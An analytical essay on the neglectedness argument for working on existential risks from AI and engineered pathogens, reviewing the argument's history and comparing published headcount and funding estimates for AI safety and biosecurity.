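# The neglectedness argument for work on existential risks from AI and pathogens

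## What the argument claims and where it came from

The neglectedness argument is that more people and money should go into preventing existential risks from artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens, because so few people work on this that one more person or dollar does an unusual amount of good. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The argument is most common in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. They mostly use it to help someone choose a career or a cause to give to.

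The strong form of the argument claims that only tens of people in the world work on existential risks from AI or pathogens. It is unclear who first gave that number, and it is no longer accurate for either field as a whole. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter in the career guide of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good through their work, makes a more careful claim. It says that "probably around 1,000" people work on AI alignment and control, and that tens work on "many other risks". Alignment means building AI systems that act as their makers intend, and control means safeguards that prevent disaster if a system does not. The 1,000 comes from Stephen McAleese's 2025 analysis of the field, which gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, so the figure covers much more than alignment and control research.

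The guide uses "tens" for one named problem, the use of AI by a person or small group to concentrate power. The footnote cites a book on the history of the world economy, evidently by mistake, so the number rests on the organisation's own knowledge of the field. For pathogens, the guide gives spending but no headcount. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, a post by a staff member of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives figures of about 160 people working full-time on existential risk from pathogens and about 10 on mirror life (bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which our immune defences would probably miss). So "tens" still holds for some problems within the two fields, but this is a weaker claim than it sounds, because any field divided finely enough will include a problem that few people work on.

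### The argument in five steps

1. Few people and little money go to preventing existential catastrophes from AI and engineered pathogens.
2. Returns diminish: the first people and dollars in a field achieve more than later ones.
3. The problem is large, and effort can reduce it at least somewhat.
4. So one more person or dollar does more good there than in a crowded field.
5. So people and money should move there.

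Counting the people who work on a risk requires a unit and a decision about which work is relevant. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working time, so two nurses who each work half the week make one FTE. Deciding which work is relevant is harder. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends around $130 billion a year on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks, and that probably less than $10 billion of this would lower the chance of a worst-case pandemic. By these estimates, someone who thinks ordinary epidemic preparedness would help a lot against an engineered pathogen would count the field as more than ten times as large.

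The claim that returns diminish rests on models and evidence. When someone paints a wall, for example, the first coat makes much more difference than the fifth. In research or policy work, the usual reason to expect diminishing returns is that people take up the most promising projects first and leave the worse ones to whoever comes later. Diminishing returns matter here because the argument is about marginal value, the good done by one more unit of resources given what others already spend. This can be very different from average value, which is the total good divided by all the units so far. If four cooks at four stoves make 200 meals in an evening, the average is 50 meals each, but a fifth cook without a stove may add only five.

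The very large numbers in the argument come from the size of the problem. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, that gives at least 10^16 future lives. Cutting the probability of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is then worth at least 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, or 100 million. This calculation doesn't use neglectedness. If you accept it and also believe that one person can plausibly achieve a cut of that size, you don't need to know how many other people are working on the problem. That number is useful to people who can't directly estimate what one person can achieve and want another way to judge it.

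80,000 Hours makes a version of the argument that leaves out future generations. It says that reducing the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone by 1% is worth about 80 million lives, given a world population of 8 billion. That is correct only if "1%" means one percentage point. If the risk is 5% and the work removes a hundredth of it, the gain is 4 million lives. Both figures are for the work of a whole field. If, as an illustration, 1,000 people together reduced the risk by the full percentage point, the average would be 80,000 lives each. If returns diminish, the next person to join would add less, perhaps much less.

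None of this shows whether the problem is tractable, meaning whether work on it would produce progress. A field can be small because nobody has noticed it, or because capable people looked at it and found nothing useful to do, and the headcount is the same in both cases. So the comparison with crowded fields holds only if any difference in tractability is too small to cancel the difference in crowding.

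The case for moving people or money into the field also depends on how they would otherwise be used, whether organisations in the field can use them, and how many others are about to make the same move. It depends on values too, because much of the case for ranking extinction above other disasters comes from giving weight to people who do not exist yet. 80,000 Hours grants part of this. It says that an amazing opportunity on a second-tier problem beats a mediocre one on a top problem, and that a great economist should probably look for a way to apply economics rather than retrain as a biologist.

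### Dung beetles

The complaint that existential risks are neglected began in academic papers, before anyone had counted the people working on them. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists the "comparative neglect of the whole area" among the features that set these risks apart, and he remarked that scholars had done more work on the life-habits of the dung fly. He gave no figures and concluded only that the subject needed more research and more public attention.

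The 2013 paper presented the figures in a chart of August 2012 search results from Scopus, a database of academic publications. The search terms included dung beetles, Star Trek, zinc oxalate and human extinction, and human extinction returned comparatively few results. The comparison was catchy and spread. Years later, a Vox article was still repeating it, quoting Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg. Two later works reran the search: *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, a light-hearted post from the effective altruism community, and *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of the whole field.

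| Search | Dung beetles | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Scopus, August 2012 (Bostrom) | about 900 | fewer than 50 |
| Google Scholar, February 2019, papers since 2018 (*Are there more papers…*) | 1,830 | 449 |
| Scopus, March 2020 (*Endgame Philosophy*) | 2,103 | 100 |

Papers on beetles outnumber relevant papers on human extinction in every search, but the margin depends heavily on the search terms. In the 2019 search, adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to "human extinction" brought the extinction count to 940. Adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts brought it to 1,180. Leaving out entries that were only citations cut the beetle count to 1,080. The extinction count was then higher, but only because it included many unrelated papers, as a check of a sample showed.

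*Endgame Philosophy* makes this point much more forcefully. The chapter objects that Bostrom defined his subject so narrowly that he excluded a huge body of work on mass violence and its prevention, and then remarked on how little work there was. In March 2020, Scopus had 7,166 papers on genocide and 138,280 on extinction, though the second figure was inflated by psychology papers, which use the word for the end of a stimulus. On JSTOR, a database mainly for the humanities and social sciences, a search for "human extinction" returned 66,809 results. That is more than JSTOR returned for "genocide", so the search probably matched texts that contained both words anywhere.

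This criticism has some force against the definition but less against the neglect claim, because most research on the history of genocide, however important, is not about how to stop an engineered pandemic or keep control of an advanced AI system. Both databases returned only a little over 100 results for "existential risk". The more serious problem with the dung beetle comparison is that papers are a poor measure of effort. The 2019 post concedes that people outside the scientific community, including governments, probably spend far more time and money on human extinction than on dung beetles. A large number of papers on an odd subject does not prove much either. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* replied to Bostrom that if a topic exists, somebody will make it their life's work.

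Bostrom did give a reason to expect neglect, and it has held up better than the chart. Safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning that everyone enjoys it whether or not they paid for it, so each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others. Most of the beneficiaries are not yet born and cannot pay anyone to provide it.

### Importance, tractability, neglectedness

Charity evaluation turned a complaint about research priorities into a method for choosing causes. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates what a given result costs, and 80,000 Hours cites its finding that some charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. Such estimates need measured results, and nobody can run a trial on preventing extinction. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to compare causes whose results can be measured with causes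 whose results can't. It used three informal criteria, known as ITN: importance (how big a problem is), tractability (how easy it is to make progress on) and neglectedness (how little effort it already receives).

In practice the neglectedness check could be very simple. In a review of global catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy asked who else was working on the problem and answered with a short list of organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Its staff could see that the field was nearly empty, but they admitted in the same review that they did not have a strong understanding of how extra funding would reduce the risk.

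80,000 Hours went further by multiplying the criteria together, so that one problem can be rated hundreds of times more pressing than another without being extreme on any single measure. The idea that causes differ this much came from global health. One of the organisation's founders traces it to data the philosopher Toby Ord showed him, which ranked health treatments in poor countries by how much ill health each prevents per dollar. The best were about 10 times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. The original analysis overstated the top result, but the best treatments stayed at the top after correction.

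From there the organisation moved from global poverty to factory farming and then to future generations, looking each time for a larger and more neglected problem. It first wrote about AI from this angle in 2013, and its first published list of pressing problems, in 2014, ranked global catastrophic risks third. The move to future generations was part of a wider shift. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a short history of the academic study of existential risk, Beard and Torres describe a first wave with a transhumanist outlook, hopeful about using technology to take humanity beyond its present limits. A second wave grew out of longtermism, which holds that doing good for people in the far future is among the most important things anyone can do today, and had close ties to effective altruism.

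The guide's present case for AI ends in two multiplications. It first estimates that work on the best global health programmes does about 100 times as much good as typical work on social problems in a rich country. This combines a factor of 20, because the world's poorest are about 20 times poorer, with a factor of 5 for choosing the best programmes. This estimate deserves more trust than the second because it can be checked against outside figures. American and British government agencies will pay over $1 million to save a life, and the $3,000 it costs through the best health programmes is about 0.3% of that. The guide then says that work on AI risk is "plausibly" another 100 times better, because it receives under 1% as much investment as global health and because the stakes are existential. This second estimate has no similar check. It rests on spending totals, a judgement about scale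 and an assumption about returns, and the guide itself says that progress on AI risk is much harder to verify than progress on health.

A method that favors neglected problems has to change its recommendations as those problems get more attention. 80,000 Hours accepts this. Now that AI risk is less neglected, it suggests looking for problems that are where AI safety was in 2015, such as the treatment of digital minds, on which "only a handful of people" work today. It has not dropped AI alignment and control, however, and estimates that someone who switches to AI risk now would still be among the first 10,000 people to work on it.

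## How many people work on existential risk from AI

The career guide's figure of about 1,000 people is one of several counts. The others range from a few hundred to a few thousand, mostly because definitions differ. Anyone counting has to decide whether to include a university researcher who works on safety but doesn't call it that, an accountant at a safety charity, and an engineer at an AI company who tries to stop a chatbot from reinforcing its users' delusions. Nobody keeps a register of these people, so each count starts from a list someone has compiled of organisations, online profiles or papers.

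### When "tens" was true

In an early article for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin estimated that "fewer than 100 people in the world" were working on how to make AI safe, while billions went into making it more powerful. As a rough check, the technical research groups in McAleese's 2025 data that existed by 2015 add up to 56 people. But he gave every organisation its 2025 headcount for each year since it began, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers are counted from 2010. Without them, the total for 2015 is 26. A reader who was around at the time guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his model's figure of about 50 was too high.

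So "tens" was accurate in 2015, at least for researchers, and it stayed in use after the field grew past 100 people. That happened sometime between 2016 and the end of 2022, when estimates were around 400, but it is hard to say exactly when. McAleese's 2025 data pass 100 in 2016, but only because they count five groups that began that year at their 2025 size. His previous count had fewer than 50 people for 2016.

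### Around 400 in 2022

In January 2023, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours published a fuller estimate in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*. He estimated that around 400 people were working directly on reducing existential risks from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, and the rest did advocacy or research on strategy and governance. He counted full-time equivalents and excluded people still building up to such a job.

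He drew on three estimates to reach 400. First, he went through AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and used each organisation's staff numbers to estimate how many people worked directly on the problem. Second, he adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic computer science. Third, he used McAleese's previous count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), with small changes to the categories.

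| Hilton's starting point | Technical FTE (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTE (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech's estimate | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |

He then took the geometric mean of the three estimates, which is the cube root of their product. That gives about 312 technical workers and 107 others, or 419 in all. An ordinary average would have given about 460. The geometric mean makes sense when an estimate could as easily be three times too high as three times too low, because one very high figure raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average.

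The technical estimates differ by a factor of three, and the highest comes from an attempt to include university departments. Every later count has the same difficulty with university researchers. Hilton acknowledged that AI Watch might lack data on some organisations, count some people twice or include people who had left, and that all three methods involved a lot of subjective judgement about who was really working on existential risk from AI.

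He also estimated that around 800 people worked in complementary roles, mainly support staff. Including them would triple the size of the field. He took the ratio of all staff to researchers at organisations where AI Watch had enough data, and applied it to the whole field. The 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so we can conclude little from the estimate except that support staff may outnumber researchers.

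Hilton spent about two days on this estimate and thought that more work was unlikely to change anyone's decision. I think that is right for his question of whether the problem is neglected at all, since both ends of his interval, 200 and 1,000 people, are very small. It is less clearly right for the neglectedness argument as a whole. On the simplest model of diminishing returns, the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already working on the problem, so a new person can expect to achieve five times as much if that number is 200 as if it is 1,000.

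On 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 people to 400. Hilton explained that the increase came from a better estimate and that the number of researchers hadn't changed much.

### McAleese's list of organisations

McAleese counted again in September 2025. He looked for organisations with ordinary web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. For each one he checked the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and then made what he called an intuitive guess at how many people worked on AI safety. He ended up with 70 organisations doing technical work and 45 doing policy, governance or advocacy. The active ones had 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTE, which he rounded to 600 and 500. (Another version of the data has 604 and 500.)

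He published the whole list, and readers found both overcounts and undercounts. Apart Research, which runs short research events, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is listed with 10, but a member of its staff put the number of technical people there at about 18. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge is listed with 25, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks from very advanced AI. The centre's estimate in the earlier discussion of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* was 5, because many of its 21 fellows also worked elsewhere. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 on the list.

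Correcting all the errors that readers caught in individual rows lowers the total of 1,100 by only 10 to 40 people, depending on which figure for Apart Research is right.

The omissions matter much more. The Berkeley researcher objected that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed. The count leaves out a university researcher who splits the week between testing language models and finding ways to align them, and someone who works on safety full-time in an ordinary computer science department but doesn't call it that. It also includes some people at safety organisations who don't work on safety, but the Berkeley researcher expected the missing people to outnumber them. Another reader said that dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing.

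McAleese's 2025 total probably leaves out some people already in the field, since he found organisations for that count that were missing from his 2022 one, but we can't tell from his revisions how many. His figures for past years went up between the two counts, and one reader argued that if this pattern continues, the 2025 total is too low by 50 to 100%. However, McAleese also changed his method. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size, and in 2025 he assumed that it had been at its current size from the start. That change would have raised the figures for past years even if he had found no new organisations.

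### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted a curve to his data and found that the technical headcount grew by 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, doubling about every three and a half years. He estimated growth of about 30% a year for non-technical work, although a straight line fitted that data well.

The 21% growth rate is probably too low. It assumes that older organisations had their present size in every past year, which makes the early field look bigger than it was and its growth look slower. If there were 30 researchers in 2015 and 620 in 2025, the average growth was about 35% a year. One reader estimated that the number of people making AI more capable grows by 30 to 40% a year and concluded that safety was falling behind. With the corrected rate, safety workers would be a roughly constant share of the people in AI.

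McAleese also tested his old model against the new data. It had predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, 22% fewer than the 620 he counted. Part of the gap comes from the new count using a longer list, which includes groups he had missed in 2022, so the gap is not clear evidence that the field grew faster than he expected.

The list itself offers better evidence of recent growth. About 240 of the technical workers, close to 40%, are at groups that began in 2023 or later, which he can't have overlooked in 2022 because they didn't exist yet. The largest of these groups is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50. Some of these workers will have moved from older groups, three of which closed in 2024, so the new groups added at most 240. On the policy side, 45 researchers listed "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles in 2022, and more than 300 did by 2025.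 Anyone can add that label, and some of the increase may only reflect the term's popularity.

### Inside the AI companies

Safety staff at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems are the hardest to count. McAleese put the number of technical safety staff at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. He added 10 non-technical staff each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none for Anthropic, and he left out Elon Musk's company xAI. When a reader said the technical numbers seemed small, he explained that he had counted teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He accepted that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

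In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion column gave a much higher number. The columnist had asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for figures, and when they declined, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people doing safety-related work at the four companies, out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3%.

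Glass.ai used a generous definition. It looked at people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and even outsiders who report bugs for a reward. It also included work on ordinary security and on protecting users' mental health, which mostly has little to do with extinction. But its search of public profiles missed anyone who doesn't describe their work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low, but none offered its own. Anthropic said the figure of 119 people attributed to it "materially understates" how many of its staff work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

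That objection is hard to assess from outside. A company has an interest in describing as much of its work as possible as safety. But someone who trains a model to follow its instructions more reliably is doing both alignment work and product development, and you can't tell from a job title how much of that person's time to count as safety work. Estimates of Anthropic's safety staff are therefore 40, 119 or well above 119, depending on the source.

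The 11,000 employees at these companies include people in sales, law and recruitment, so the 3% figure doesn't mean that the other 97% are making AI more powerful. A small team can also achieve a great deal. According to the column, a core team of about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of the work on protein folding for which its chief executive shared a Nobel Prize.

Replacing McAleese's 105 people at these companies with Glass.ai's 373 raises his total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. The two counts use different definitions, so this shows only roughly how much the companies affect the total.

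### Papers, and China

Counting publications is another way to look for people who don't work at a safety organisation. The commonly quoted figure is that 1 to 3% of AI papers concern safety. The number of machine learning papers has been doubling roughly every two years, so safety work can grow fast while its share stays the same. The share also depends heavily on the definition of safety. A paper on getting a chatbot to ignore malicious instructions may count, whether or not its authors were thinking about anything like human extinction. To estimate the number of people from the number of papers, you would also need to know how many papers each researcher writes in a year and how many authors each paper has.

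Counting papers is most useful for China, where the lists of organisations are weakest. McAleese's technical list includes only one Chinese group, at Peking University, which he counted as 10 people. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) summarises a July 2026 survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. These groups and others produced 57 papers on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025.

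That is an increase of nearly 60% in ten months, but two single months are weak evidence of a trend, because researchers tend to finish papers just before conference deadlines. The number of groups is more informative. If the other 27 were as large as the one at Peking University, they would add 270 people to McAleese's count. The real addition could be much smaller, since many members of a university group will be students or will work on safety only part-time. EconoTimes also reports that Nick Corvino, who writes about Chinese AI, thinks China has few established full-time jobs for independent safety researchers. If he is right, most of the Chinese field works inside universities and companies, where people are least likely to be included in a count of dedicated safety organisations.

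### The number in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a count of the whole field for 2026. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader that the organisation had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction), but that these were still unpublished. He thought, from knowing the organisations in the field, that the number of people working on misalignment was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands.

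80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* similarly estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the economically valuable work that human minds can do. It doesn't explain how it reached this estimate, but it suggests that McAleese's 1,100 may be an undercount because he included only organisations that call their work AI safety.

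| Date | Who counted, and whom | Number | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | McAleese's later data: technical researchers | 56 | Too high, because it uses 2025 headcounts |
| 2015 | A reader's recollection: researchers on existential risk from AI | at most 30 | One person's memory |
| End of 2022 | Hilton: people working directly on the risk | 400 FTE (200 to 1,000) | Leaves out support staff; academia is mostly guesswork |
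| September 2025 | McAleese: people at AI safety organisations | about 1,100 FTE | Misses many academics, company staff and Chinese groups |
| March 2026 | Glass.ai: safety staff of all kinds at four companies | 373 | Includes work unrelated to extinction; misses staff without public profiles |
| July 2026 | Concordia AI: key Chinese research groups | 28 groups | Counts groups and papers, not people |
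| Undated | 80,000 Hours: people focused on the most important AGI risks | a few thousand | Gives no method |

Adjusting McAleese's number could bring it close to theirs. One more year of growth at his rates would raise it from 1,100 to about 1,400, and also using Glass.ai's figure for the companies would raise it to about 1,600. The Chinese groups, the academics and the missing organisations would add an unknown number of people. A total of 2,000 to 3,000 seems plausible to me, but counting only full-time work aimed at existential risk could still give about 1,000.

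Trainees make the answer even more uncertain. AI safety research fellowships, which last a few months, may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese found in the whole field a year earlier. Hilton's rule would exclude people still preparing for a job in the field, while Glass.ai included fellows at the companies it examined. If each fellowship lasted three months, the fellows would add up to 500 to 625 FTE over the year. Many fellows will go on to permanent jobs and others will leave the field, so the number of graduates this year is a poor guide to next year's headcount.

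Even the higher estimates leave the field small by most standards. 80,000 Hours points out that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has over 8,000. For climate change, Britain alone had around 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs in 2023, but that figure covers whole industries, and an equally broad count for AI would include everyone whose job makes AI products more secure or dependable. The comparison with the Nature Conservancy has a milder form of the same problem, because its staff do many kinds of conservation work and few of them work on a risk to human survival. I don't think these problems show that AI safety is crowded, but they make the ratio between two fields even less certain than the size of either.

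### Where "tens" may still hold

"Tens of people" now understates the number working on existential risk from AI by a factor of at least ten, though it may still be right for narrower problems. In June 2026, *PSA*, by Nguyen and peterbarnett (a username), claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, and some scattered individuals. They said most other people in AI safety test what models can do, assess risks, work on control or policy, or study how misalignment arises. They didn't call this division of work a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment.

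McAleese's list gives this some support. He put each organisation in a single category, and the active ones under "agent foundations" (the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act) and "theoretical AI safety research" have 12 people in total. This count excludes individuals and any theorists inside larger organisations, but the total would probably still be in the tens with them included.

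Many replies to *PSA* rejected the definition. One researcher estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, if you include people who develop ways to supervise AI on tasks that humans can't easily check, or who study why honesty trained in one setting does or doesn't carry over to another. Another asked why *PSA* counted the Alignment Research Center's ambitious interpretability work but not work that builds on existing interpretability methods. The authors dropped their original title, which they came to see as needlessly provocative, and said they weren't confident about which work to count.

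The disagreement is mostly about whether methods that work on present models will also work on far more capable ones. If they won't, most of those few hundred people are solving a different and easier problem, and only tens are working on the hard one. But if the methods work well enough to align the first superintelligent systems, those systems might help to align their successors, and nobody would need a method that works at every level of ability. So anyone who says that only tens of people work on AI alignment is assuming that present methods won't work on far more capable models, which researchers have not settled.

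## How many people work on engineered pandemics

The figure of about 160 people working full-time on existential risk from pathogens comes from one person, Chris Bakerlee, who published it in May 2026. He works on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as cwbakerlee.

That figure covers natural diseases as well as engineered pandemics (outbreaks of pathogens that people deliberately modified or built), but the difference is probably small. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* (2026), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Bakerlee's team, attributes more than 99% of the biological risk of human extinction to technology. He argues that natural pathogens evolve to spread, not to kill everyone, and that humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years.

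### Whom the 160 includes

Bakerlee left out people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job, so an official who spends half of every week planning for a catastrophic pandemic isn't counted. If, for example, 1,000 officials and academics each gave a tenth of their time to the problem, they would add up to 100 FTE, but the 160 would include none of them. He also left out people whose work helps somewhat but isn't aimed directly at the problem. He included everyone at organisations that focus on existential risk from pathogens, even those who care more about ordinary outbreaks.

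McAleese's count of about 1,100 people in AI safety is the closest equivalent to Bakerlee's count of 160, because it also consists mostly of staff at dedicated organisations. By these counts, AI safety has about seven times as many people. Bakerlee compared his 160 people with more than 200 organisations working on AI safety, but that comparison is less informative because organisations vary widely in size.

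He published no list of the organisations he counted, so readers can't check his figure as they checked McAleese's. He also has a reason to prefer a low number. Coefficient Giving is a leading funder of this work, and his post urged people to join the field and offered them funding, introductions and advice. But someone in his job hears from many of the groups that want money for this work, so few people are better placed to count the people in it. Even if he missed half the field, the true number would be 320, less than a third of McAleese's figure for AI.

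The count may go out of date quickly, though. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the AI team at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on detecting new pathogens and on the biological risks of AI, tripled its headcount in 2025. That might mean only a dozen new people, which would still be about 8% of the count of 160.

Funding has grown even faster. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it made $30 million in biosecurity grants in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. That 2026 total is more than $900,000 for each of the 160 people in Bakerlee's count. Few jobs cost that much, so some of the money must be going to equipment, later years, people outside his count, or people not yet hired.

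### Where "tens" still holds

The clearest case is mirror bacteria, mirror-image organisms that our immune defences would probably miss. Nobody has built any, but if someone did and the bacteria escaped, they could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with few natural predators to keep their numbers down.

Bakerlee estimates that about 10 people work full-time on the risk from mirror bacteria, so by that count even "tens" is too high. They aim to get governments to restrict the creation of mirror bacteria and the most dangerous technologies leading up to it. He thinks a capable newcomer could become a strong voice on the subject in their own country within months, which would be hard to imagine in climate policy.

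The figure of 10 leaves out most of the effort so far. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* describes how 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates and many who had been working towards mirror bacteria, published a warning in December 2024. They presumably had other jobs, so few of them would count under Bakerlee's rules. Snyder-Beattie believes recent efforts have dramatically reduced the chance that a well-intentioned scientist will make these bacteria. If he is right, a small group achieved a lot in a field where almost no one else was working, as the neglectedness argument would predict. But some of the easiest progress may then already have been made, and the next person to join would be working on binding laws in many countries, which is slower.

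A second small group works on defence-in-depth, meaning protection that still works after someone has released a pathogen. It includes protective equipment, clean indoor air, early detection and rapid development of vaccines and drugs. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* (2026) estimates that "potentially fewer than 30" people work specifically on this, and says that one cohort of at least 20 fellows could therefore greatly expand the field's capacity. The organisers were recruiting those fellows, so, like Bakerlee, they have an interest in a low number. It is also unclear whom they counted. Large companies make respirators and air filters, and governments pay for vaccine research, so the estimate must cover only people who do this work with the worst pandemics in mind.

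### The broad field

Governments spend far more on disease outbreaks than you would guess from these headcounts. The United States spent an estimated $17 billion on biodefence in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, which regards this as modest growth after a pandemic that killed at least seven million people. US prices rose by more than a quarter over those years, so spending grew by only about a quarter in real terms. Coefficient Giving's $150 million is just over 0.5% of the 2026 US figure.

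The American total may not keep growing. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut $361 million, or about 36%, from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies. It would also have cut $100 million from Project BioShield, which buys the finished products, $150 million from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and $5.4 billion, about half the budget, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

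These were requests, and Congress decides what agencies receive. They are also a poor guide to work on extreme risks, because much of what the Centers for Disease Control does has nothing to do with pandemics. The 2026 federal budget includes money to develop a Biothreat Radar Detection System. SecureBio believes that, with the right design, this system could give reliable early warning across the country. A government that built such a system and ran it well could do more about engineered pandemics than before, even if it cut its total health spending by billions.

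International institutions are much smaller. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. Its Implementation Support Unit, a small office in Geneva, is the core of the secretariat for the convention's meetings, according to UN Talent's vacancy notice *Political Affairs Officer*. *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), describes how the unit looked to an initiative launched in 2020 for money to help African countries put the treaty into practice.

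CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, notes that people often call the convention weak because it lacks an institutional structure and formal verification, but that biological weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared. Bakerlee's rules don't make clear whether his count should include the unit's staff. The staff work against biological weapons full-time, but the treaty covers many weapons that could never threaten humanity as a whole.

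Whether biosecurity is more neglected than AI safety depends on whether you count everyone who works on outbreaks or only the people who work on the worst ones. 80,000 Hours considers AI safety more neglected because public health and biosecurity are larger and better established. Ajeya Cotra, in *Ajeya's quick takes*, concluded the opposite. She put existential risk at about 20 to 30% from AI and 1 to 3% from biology, but thought biology so much more neglected that a number of generalists in effective altruism should probably move from AI to biosecurity. Both can be right if 80,000 Hours means the larger group and Cotra means the smaller one. Someone choosing between the fields therefore has to decide how much ordinary work on outbreaks helps with the worst ones.

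### Spending that also lowers the extreme risk

Snyder-Beattie argues for physical protection on the grounds that people could design an enormous variety of pathogens, but there are only a few routes into the body, such as food, broken skin and air. Clean water, disinfectant and protective clothing can block most of these routes fairly easily. Air is the hardest to protect, which is why respiratory diseases still cause pandemics in rich countries that have largely eliminated waterborne ones. A good respirator or air filter stops particles regardless of which pathogen they carry, so nobody needs to identify the pathogen in advance.

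By this reasoning, a hospital that buys respirators for the next flu pandemic also buys some protection against an engineered one. Reusable rubber respirators typically filter out 99% of particles, cost less than $50, and last more than 10 years in storage. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, used a model to estimate that a stockpile for essential workers worldwide would cost around $50 billion over 20 years. That is $2.5 billion a year, or about 2% of the $130 billion the world already spends on outbreaks. If the model is roughly right, a small shift within ordinary budgets would do more to protect people from engineered pandemics than all the philanthropic grants so far.

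Respirators may not be enough against a pathogen that persists outdoors, as mirror bacteria might. People would need clean air at home for months, and Bakerlee wants someone to develop and test instructions for turning a bedroom into a clean room with household materials. His colleagues cut the hardest-to-filter particles by a factor of about 30 in rough trials with only tape and towels, but his target is a factor of 1,000.

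A reader questioned whether even that would be enough if inhaling a single bacterium could kill. Bakerlee replied that his team is unsure what level of protection people would need, but expects outdoor concentrations to be low in many places. He added that the protection might only have to last a year or a few years while others develop something better. Another reader pointed out that fans and filters depend on the power grid.

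Some work on early detection also counts. Health services mostly notice a new disease when people fall ill, so they could miss a pathogen that spreads for a long time without symptoms, as HIV does. SecureBio and others instead sequence all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater, and look for anything that is spreading or shows signs of modification. This would also catch ordinary outbreaks earlier, so public health agencies have reasons to fund it other than preventing extinction. Counting flu patients in hospitals would help much less against a designed pathogen.

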